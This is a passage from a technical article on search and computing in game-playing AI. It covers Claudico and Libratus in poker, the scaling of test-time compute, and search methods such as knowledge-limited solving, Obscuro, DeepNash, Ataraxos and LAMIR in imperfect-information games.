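Hardware was still limited ten years later. In *ACPC 2017*, the call for that year's competition, Waugh (2016) told entrants that the rented Amazon machines were "quite a bit less powerful than many desktop machines". The maximum size of an entry had just gone up to 250 GB. According to *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015), Claudico's strategy took up about two terabytes, so it would have needed heavy compression to fit. The storage limit should have favored search, since Burch and colleagues invented re-solving partly to avoid storing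 whole strategies. But the limit on processing power favored precomputation, and a program like Libratus couldn't have entered.

The scoring probably mattered more. AAAI, which hosted the event, announced in 2007 that it would judge programs on whether they could beat any opponent head to head, how much they could win from weaker ones, or both, but neither criterion measures exploitability.

Rankings by total winnings depended heavily on who else entered. In 2006, Monash BPP lost 723 and 527 mbb/h to the top two programs but still finished third of four because it won 1,168 from the last-place program. The top entries were often statistically tied. The University of Alberta lists Prelude, Hyperborean and Slumbot as tied in one of the 2014 no-limit rankings, and Nyx, Prelude and Slumbot as tied in the other.

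Matches between programs also hid the weaknesses that search fixes. Ganzfried points out that the other entries mostly played fixed approximations of an equilibrium too, and didn't look for mistakes to exploit. Local best response, which revealed losses of several big blinds per hand, appeared only in 2016.

But the competition can't explain the whole delay. Carnegie Mellon had access to supercomputers and arranged its own matches against people, where none of these limits applied.

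### Claudico against the professionals

A person who adapts tests a program's weaknesses much better, but matches against people were rare. The University of Alberta's limit program Polaris played four matches of 500 duplicate hands in 2007, winning one, tying one and losing two. An improved version won three, lost two and tied one the next year. Nobody held a comparable match in no-limit until April 2015, when Claudico played 20,000 hands against each of Dong Kim, Jason Les, Bjorn Li and Doug Polk. Ganzfried writes that Claudico's team had until then tested its programs only against other programs.

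The match lasted two weeks and had a $100,000 purse. To reduce the effect of luck, the organizers dealt the same cards twice, giving one professional the cards that Claudico held against another. The professionals won 732,713 chips in total, or 91.6 mbb/h, although Les lost 80,482.

Spice and Watts, who announced the result for Carnegie Mellon and the casino, called it a statistical tie. Ganzfried called it a "relatively decisive win for the humans", significant at the 90% level but not at 95%. Ganzfried's description is more accurate, since missing the 95% level doesn't make a loss this large a tie.

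Those significance levels also show that the match could reliably detect only large edges. If the test was two-sided, the 95% margin of error was between about 92 and 109 mbb/h. Detecting an edge of 50 mbb/h, which a professional would consider good, would have taken at least 270,000 hands, or more than six weeks of play at the same rate. A team therefore couldn't use matches like this to choose between two designs.

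The professionals' comments were more useful than the score. Polk thought Claudico played best on the river, where it used endgame solving, and that its biggest weakness was misjudging the pot size after unusual bets. Ganzfried concluded that searching on earlier rounds was a promising solution.

The river solver had its own weakness because it still grouped hands. With public cards of J♠ T♠ 4♠ K♣ Q♥, it put both 3♠ 2♣ and 3♣ 2♣ in its worst bucket, although 3♠ 2♣ is better for a huge bluff because its spade rules out some of the opponent's flushes. The team removed the largest bets partway through the match for this reason. Kim later said, however, that the professionals' own analysis showed Claudico had been making money with those bets.

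### What changed with Libratus

In January 2017, Libratus won 147 mbb/h from Kim, Les, Daniel McCauley and Jimmy Chou over 120,000 hands. Treating the hands as independent gives a p-value of 0.0002. Libratus also beat each player individually, including the two who had played Claudico.

Brown and Sandholm designed the conditions to favor the humans. The professionals chose the schedule, received each day's hands (including the cards Libratus had folded), used analysis software in the evenings and coordinated which bet sizes to try. They split $200,000 according to their results.

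| | Claudico | Libratus |
|---|---|---|
| Result (mbb/h) | −91.6 | +147 |
| Where search usually starts | River | Turn |
| Hands grouped during search | Yes | No |
| Unusual bets | Translated before the river | Translated before the turn |
| Core hours for the blueprint | 1–3 million | 3 million |
| Work during the match | More computation on the overall strategy | Up to three new bet sizes a night |

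So the two matches don't compare a program without search to one with it. Libratus had a much finer blueprint, which didn't group hands before the turn and used 2.5 million buckets on the turn and 1.25 million on the river. Tartanian7, the basis for Claudico, used 30,000 buckets on each round after the first. Libratus also changed its bet sizes by up to 8% from one hand to the next during search, which forced the professionals to keep adjusting. Its nightly repairs covered the first-round bets that the professionals used most and that were furthest from any size in the blueprint.

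Tests against Baby Tartanian8, the winner of the 2016 competition, separate some of these effects. The margins are 95% confidence intervals.

| Version of Libratus | Win rate (mbb/h) |
|---|---:|
| Blueprint | −8 ± 15 |
| Blueprint with rounded probabilities | 18 ± 21 |
| Search, using only bet sizes that Baby Tartanian8 knew | 59 ± 28 |
| Full search | 63 ± 28 |

The blueprint alone was about as strong as the previous champion. Search added 67 mbb/h to it, or 41 mbb/h compared with the rounded version of the blueprint. In the third row, Libratus couldn't gain by confusing its opponent with unfamiliar bets, so the result is good evidence that search made the largest difference to its play against programs. Nobody tested the nightly repairs separately, so their contribution against the professionals is unknown. They could have mattered more in that match, since people look for gaps in a blueprint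 and Baby Tartanian8 didn't.

### How much computing time Libratus used

Published figures for Libratus range from 3 million to 25 million core hours, mostly because they count different things. Brown and Sandholm give a total of about 12 million, including exploratory experiments. About 3 million went into the blueprints, 1.5 million into search during the match and 1.5 million into the repairs. The remaining 6 million or so presumably went into the experiments and other work.

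Brown, in *Equilibrium Finding for Large Adversarial Imperfect-Information Games*, counts only the 3 million, at a cost of about 100,000 dollars. The 25 million figure comes from Communications of the ACM and probably includes idle cores. Libratus used only 14 of the 28 cores on each node because memory access was the bottleneck, so counting all 28 would turn 12 million into 24 million.

Carnegie Mellon University announced a figure of 15 million before the match, and Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *Life Isn’t Chess—Times Six* later repeated it. That figure is hard to reconcile with the later, itemized breakdown in the Libratus paper, which is more reliable.

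Estimates of Claudico's computing time also vary. Brown and Sandholm (2015), in *Claudico*, report more than one million core hours, while Sandholm told TOP500 it took two to three million. By either estimate, Libratus's blueprint took at most about three times as much computing time, although on faster processors. Libratus's algorithm was also about three times faster because it skipped unpromising actions.

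### Twenty seconds or a model 100,000 times larger

According to an AI-generated summary of a talk, published by TwinMind, Brown said that letting a poker program search for 20 seconds per hand helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Brown first assumed the result was a bug. Three years of doctoral work on larger models had increased their scale only 100-fold.

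The claim probably goes back to the 2017 exploitability tests in shortened hold'em. Brown and Sandholm didn't report such a ratio with those results, but it can be estimated from their numbers. Their coarsest blueprint has 200 buckets on the last round. The table gives an estimate of how many buckets a blueprint would need without search to match the exploitability of this one with their best form of search.

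| Game | Exploitability before search (mbb/h) | After search (mbb/h) | Buckets needed to match it without search | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Small flop hold'em | 88.7 | 9.6 | about 27,000 | 140 |
| Large flop hold'em | 283.7 | 49.1 | about 21,000 | 110 |
| Turn hold'em | 684.6 | 113.3 | about 36 million | 180,000 |

Only the first two ratios lie within the range that Brown and Sandholm tested. Their finest blueprint for turn hold'em had 20,000 buckets and was still three times as exploitable as search from the coarsest one. The third ratio is an extrapolation based on the assumption that exploitability keeps falling by 29% with every tenfold increase in buckets, as it did on average between 200 and 20,000. But the game has only 55 million distinct turn hands, and a blueprint that gave each its own bucket would have no error from grouping. Exploitability must therefore fall faster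 at some point, so the real ratio is probably lower.

A ratio of 100,000 is thus a plausible extrapolation for one medium-sized game, while the other two games give a ratio of around 100. These ratios compare the number of buckets, not training time, and are based on exploitability rather than winnings. Brown's thesis slides also include a chart comparing search with a blueprint in "a medium-sized game", but it varies the number of values per leaf, not the size of the blueprint.

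Nobody can check the claim directly for full no-limit hold'em, because a blueprint with 100,000 times Libratus's computing time would take 300 billion core hours. The 20-second figure matches Modicum rather than Libratus, which averaged 13 seconds per hand. Libratus's search also used a lot of computation, averaging 12.5 core hours per hand on 50 nodes during the match, though that probably includes time when the processors were waiting for the professionals.

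The show notes to Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a 2025 interview with Brown, give smaller ratios, equating one unit of computation at the time of use with a model 1,000 to 10,000 times larger. The notes don't derive this range from any poker experiment.

### From poker to language models

Brown, who now works at OpenAI, sees the same pattern in language models. In an earlier interview, Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR*, Brown observed that developers were spending more and more on training while the computation per answer stayed fixed. Brown expected huge gains from a general way to use more computation per answer, and noted that the methods for poker and Go worked only in their own domains. Reasoning models, which generate a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, are the general method Brown had in mind. The 2026 slides present them as a second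 way to scale, alongside training.

Poker supports the broad point that a field can spend years enlarging its models while leaving a better use of computation largely unexplored, but it's a poor guide to how large the gains should be for language models. A poker program searches with the exact rules and knows the payoff at the end of every hand, and CFR provably approaches an equilibrium. A language model working on an open-ended question usually has none of these advantages. Brown makes the related point that self-play leads to an unbeatable strategy in two-player zero-sum games but has no such guarantee elsewhere.

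The two cases also differ in how good the model has to be before search helps. Brown told Latent Space that extra thinking would have done almost nothing for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, because a model needs a certain level of ability first. In turn hold'em, search helped the weakest blueprint at least as much as the strongest, removing 83% of the exploitability of the coarsest and 80% of that of the finest. The difference is probably because the poker solver gets the rules and payoffs from the game itself, while a language model has to reason mostly from what it learned in training.

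## Search when there are too many hidden states to list

Programs such as ReBeL can track full ranges in heads-up hold'em because each player has at most 1,326 possible hands and both players see every bet. Some board games have far too many possible hidden states for a computer to list.

### Counting the hidden states

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on their side of the board, and the players then take turns moving. The opponent can see where the pieces are but learns their types only when two pieces meet in battle. A player wins by capturing the opponent's flag. Each set has eight scouts, six bombs, five miners and several other repeated pieces, so the number of possible arrangements is

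$$\frac{40!}{8!\,6!\,5!\,(4!)^3\,3!\,2!}\approx 1.4\times10^{33}$$

At four bytes per probability, one player's range would fill more than five billion yottabytes. The two players together have roughly $10^{66}$ possible arrangements, though *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) mistakenly gives that number for each player.

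Fog of War chess is chess with two main changes. Players see only the squares their own pieces can move to, and they win by capturing the king. A program can usually list the positions consistent with what it has seen. Zhang and Sandholm (2026), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, report an average of about 17,000 such positions when their program Obscuro played itself. But the number can be much larger. If both players push all their pawns until they block each other, each side can arrange its other eight pieces on the 24 squares behind its pawns in about two billion ways.

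The bigger problem is that, to predict the opponent's moves, a program needs the positions that the opponent considers possible. The opponent's moves depend on what the program would do in those positions, so the program also needs the positions it would consider possible in each of them, and so on. The positions this chain reaches form the common-knowledge set. In heads-up hold'em, this set contains at most 1.6 million pairs of hands. With the blocked pawns, it contains about $4\times10^{18}$ positions, and ordinary re-solving would have to start its tree from all of them.

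### Knowledge-limited subgame solving

In *Subgame solving without common knowledge* (2021), Zhang and Sandholm propose following the chain for only a step or two. They illustrate this with a game in which each player gets a hint about a number from 1 to 100. If the number is 50, the first player learns that it is 50 or 51, and the second learns that it is 49 or 50. Both then choose heads or tails, with payoffs that depend on the number.

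The first player knows that the opponent must be considering either 49 and 50 or 51 and 52. But an opponent who considers 52 possible would have to allow for a first player who considers 53 possible. The common-knowledge set therefore contains all 100 numbers. Knowledge-limited subgame solving, in the version Zhang and Sandholm tested, treats the numbers as follows:

- At 50 and 51, which the first player considers possible, it computes a new strategy.
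- At 49 and 52, which only the opponent may consider possible, it keeps the first player's blueprint strategy. These numbers still matter because they affect what the opponent earns from each choice.
- It discards the other 96 numbers.

This makes the subgame much smaller but gives up the guarantee of safe re-solving. Suppose a player sees a number from 1 to 100, the opponent sees nothing, and they play matching pennies for a dollar. The opponent wins if both choose the same side. Under the blueprint, the player chooses heads 52% of the time whatever the number, and so loses an average of 4 cents per game to an opponent who always chooses heads.

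Now the player searches after seeing the number 17, assuming that they will keep following the blueprint at the other 99 numbers. Heads would still be too common overall, so the best correction is to choose tails every time at 17. A search at any other number gives the same answer, so the player always chooses tails and can lose the whole dollar.

Zhang and Sandholm proved that some form of safety returns under any of three conditions:

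- The program saves each new solution in its blueprint for later games but doesn't use it in the current one.
- It searches only at information sets that the opponent can always tell apart, with a restriction on which earlier ones it must include.
- The blueprint is already an exact equilibrium. An opponent can then profit from the changes only by leaving equilibrium play, which makes the opponent exploitable too.

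None of these helps much in a large game. The first rules out the search when it is most needed, the second limits where the program can search, and a program with an exact equilibrium has little reason to search.

The method did better in experiments than the theory guarantees. Zhang and Sandholm deliberately weakened blueprints for nine small games and variants, then applied the method at every decision. Exploitability fell in all nine, by 1% in a version of Leduc hold'em and by 100% in a version of Goofspiel. But in the game with hints about a number, exploitability rose more than sevenfold. Their first Fog of War chess program used the method and lost 9–1 to the top-rated player.

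### Obscuro

Obscuro, their next program, was the first to play Fog of War chess at a superhuman level. It has no blueprint for the whole game, so it uses its solution from the previous move instead. On each turn it works as follows:

1. Update the list of all positions consistent with what it has seen.
2. Take the tree from the previous move, and keep the positions it considers possible and those the opponent might then consider possible. If there are fewer than 256 of the first kind, add random ones from the list. For each added position, assume that the opponent knows it exactly.
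3. Give the opponent the option to stop, as in safe re-solving, and run a variant of CFR on the tree.
4. While CFR runs, keep growing the tree, as Student of Games does. Value each new position with Stockfish, a program for ordinary chess.
5. When time runs out, choose randomly among at most three of the most likely moves. If the solution doesn't look safe, always play the most likely one.

Unlike the 2021 method, Obscuro also computes new strategies for itself at positions that only the opponent may consider possible. This lets it plan longer bluffs. In one game, it took a defended piece with its bishop because the opponent couldn't see whether recapturing would cost them their queen.

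Obscuro scored 85% against the 2021 program over 1,000 games, counting draws as half a win. It won 97 of 100 games against people of various levels and 16 of 20 against the top-ranked player, running on a desktop computer with a six-core processor. Zhang and Sandholm also matched it against versions of itself that each lacked one feature:

| What the weaker version lacked | Obscuro's score |
|---|---:|
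| Stockfish's evaluation (a simple count of pieces and visible squares instead) | 81.9% |
| Limits on randomizing the final move | 70.2% |
| New strategies at positions only the opponent may consider possible | 58.0% |
| Tree growth in which only one player explores at a time | 53.3% |

The largest difference in the table came from Stockfish, whose evaluation is a neural network trained for ordinary chess. Obscuro therefore depends on a lot of training that somebody else did, although Zhang and Sandholm describe it as completely based on search. The search matters too, since Obscuro with the simple evaluation still scored 55% against the 2021 program, which used Stockfish.

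More thinking time helped, with diminishing returns. With an eighth of a second per move, the program scored 56.4% against a copy of itself with half that time. With 16 seconds per move, it scored 52.3% against a copy with 8.

### DeepNash: Stratego without search

Obscuro's method doesn't work for Stratego, because a program can't list the possible positions and has no equivalent of Stockfish to use. In 2022, Perolat and colleagues at DeepMind judged that existing search methods were intractable for Stratego and trained a program, DeepNash, to play without search. Its neural network chooses each move based on the visible board, its own pieces and the recent moves.

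Self-play in games with hidden information tends to cycle, as when rock gives way to paper, paper to scissors and scissors to rock. DeepNash's training algorithm, Regularized Nash Dynamics (RNaD), prevents this by penalizing departures from a fixed reference strategy. Once the strategy stabilizes, it becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. In simple games, the sequence of references provably converges to an equilibrium.

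DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the Gravon website in April 2022 and ranked third on the site. Perolat and colleagues concluded that it had reached human expert level. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) argue that this test was easier than it looked, because most strong players had already left Gravon and the opponents didn't know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including losses to most of the highest-ranked players it met. Sokota and colleagues built a competing program, but the championship results support their view that DeepNash was strong but not superhuman.

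### Ataraxos: sampling the hidden pieces

Their program, Ataraxos, does search. It learns through self-play to arrange its pieces and to move them. A separate belief network then learns from these games to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. Given what a player can see, it assigns types to the hidden pieces one at a time, so it can generate likely arrangements without listing all of them. Ataraxos chooses each move as follows:

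1. Sample possible boards from the belief network.
2. For each legal move, play on from these boards for up to 40 turns, with the move network choosing for both sides.
3. Average the network's predictions of who will win from the resulting positions. This gives the move an estimated value, $q(a)$.
4. Use these values to make one more training update, but only to the probabilities for the current decision. Draw a move from the result.

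With the settings that Sokota and colleagues used in their main match, the update amounts to

$$\pi'(a)\propto\left[\pi(a)^{0.02}\,\rho(a)^{0.002}\,e^{q(a)}\right]^{1/0.022}$$

$\pi(a)$ is the network's probability for a move, and $\rho(a)$ is the move's probability under a random reference strategy. Suppose two moves are equally likely under both, but one has a value 0.02 higher on a scale where a win is 1 and a loss is −1. The probability of the higher-valued move rises from 50% to about 71%.

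The update has to stay close to the network's strategy. When the team removed the term that enforces this, Ataraxos played far worse than the network alone. In the simulated games, the opponent plays like the network, so an unrestricted search learns to exploit habits that real opponents don't have. Unsafe solving in poker can fail for a similar reason.

In 2025, Ataraxos won 15, lost 1 and drew 4 of its 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. According to AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, Niemeijer knew that the program wouldn't adapt, and he could look for weaknesses throughout the series. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games at that year's world championship.

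### How much search added

Sokota and colleagues tested the trained networks with and without search in three games. Barrage is a version of Stratego with eight pieces per player, and *dou dizhu* is a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third. PerfectDou was the previous best program for *dou dizhu*.

| Test | Network alone | With search |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stratego, Elo rating | 2095 | 2218 |
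| Barrage, score against Niemeijer over 50 games | 55% | 67% |
| *Dou dizhu*, average points against PerfectDou | 0.152 | 0.199 |

The full search gained Ataraxos 123 Elo points, a difference that corresponds to an expected score of about 67%. It used about 1.26 seconds of graphics-card time per move instead of 0.004. A search that took 0.26 seconds gained 74 points, or about 60% of the gain in about a fifth of the time. When the team replaced the belief network with one that assumed the opponent played randomly, the gain from the full search fell from 123 points to 53, although the margins of error are wide.

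In *dou dizhu*, the network alone accounted for about three quarters of the advantage over PerfectDou. In Barrage, the network had beaten three of the world's four top-ranked players before the team added search. Niemeijer did worse in the second series, despite having had 50 games to study a very similar strategy. But the difference of 12 percentage points has a margin of error of about 18 points, so we can't tell from these games how much search helped.

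Search also helped in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The average score rose with each additional player who used search. When every player searched, two-player teams got a perfect score in 78% of games and three-player teams in 90%.

Training therefore accounts for most of Ataraxos's strength, and probably for most of its lead over DeepNash. However, the two programs have never played each other, and nobody has reported a full Stratego match between Ataraxos's network alone and a top player. Better training methods also made Ataraxos much cheaper to train. It learned from about 160 million games for less than \$8,000, while DeepNash used 5.5 billion games and, by Sokota and colleagues' estimate, \$3 million to \$4.5 million of computing.

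This search method updates the strategy only once, which limits how far it can move from its starting point. Poker programs run hundreds of CFR iterations per decision, so they can move much further. Sokota and colleagues suggest combining their approach with knowledge-limited solving, so that extra computing time would keep improving the strategy.

### Learning a small game to search

Ataraxos samples hidden states, but a program can also group them, as poker abstractions do. LAMIR, from *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games*, learns its own abstract game. It sorts all of a player's information sets at a public state into a fixed number of groups, $L$. It also learns the legal moves and the payoffs, so CFR can search the small abstract game without the real rules.

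The main test was Goofspiel with hidden bids. Players use numbered cards to bid for prizes and learn only who won each round. In large versions, more than $10^{18}$ states can be consistent with what both players know. The table shows LAMIR's win rate against a strategy trained for the same number of games with RNaD, DeepNash's algorithm.

| What LAMIR used to group information sets | 10 cards | 13 cards | 15 cards |
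|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Legal moves | 54% | 61% | 80% |
| RNaD's strategy | 62% | 58% | 62% |

Even crude groups made search useful, but the best way to form them changed with the size of the game, and the reason isn't clear from the experiments. Finer groups also require more computation. Doubling $L$ can make the search tree four times larger, because the tree pairs each group of one player with each group of the other.

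LAMIR has some of the same problems as poker abstraction. With too few groups, the small game has imperfect recall, so CFR loses its usual guarantee in many games. LAMIR also doesn't reduce the number of actions or model chance events. Poker has many possible bets and randomly dealt cards, so LAMIR isn't ready to replace hand buckets there.

### Training during the game

Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, remove the limit of one update. Their program copies its network and continues to train the copy by self-play from the current situation. A belief model supplies the hidden states. After the game, the program goes back to the original network, because changes that help in one situation can make the network worse in others.

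One version imitates safe re-solving without building a tree. A small temporary network learns when the opponent would rather stop than continue, and the main network trains less on situations where the opponent would stop. Another version uses unsafe solving, with a penalty that keeps the new strategy close to the original.

Kubicek and colleagues proved a bound on the damage when a program solves a whole game with such a penalty. If the original strategies have an exploitability of $\epsilon$, the penalty has weight $\eta$ and no payoff is larger than $R$, then the exploitability of the new ones is at most

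$$\epsilon+R\sqrt{\frac{4\epsilon}{\eta}}$$

With the weight of 0.2 used in the experiments and payoffs of at most 1, the bound allows exploitability to rise from 0.01 to about 0.46. This is too loose to guarantee good play, and the bound doesn't cover a program that searches separately at every decision.

In small games, the extra training greatly improved weak strategies. But with the strongest starting strategies for Goofspiel and Leduc hold'em, the version based on safe re-solving made play slightly more exploitable. Safe re-solving's guarantee requires an exact solution, but the belief model, value estimates and short training time all introduced errors.

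The tests in larger games compare search and training more directly than the Ataraxos results do. Both sides got the same extra computing time at each decision. One used it to train on the current situation, while the other continued training its strategy for the whole game. In Battleship, the side that trained on the current situation won more than 80% of games. A single update of the kind Ataraxos makes gave only a small improvement.

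These figures don't show that the method would beat Ataraxos. Each original strategy came from 72 hours of training on one graphics card, compared with about 2,700 card-hours for Ataraxos's self-play, so they had much more room for improvement. The program also took 10 or 30 seconds per decision. The extra time didn't always help, and the version that considered only hidden states consistent with the player's own information tended to do worse when given more.
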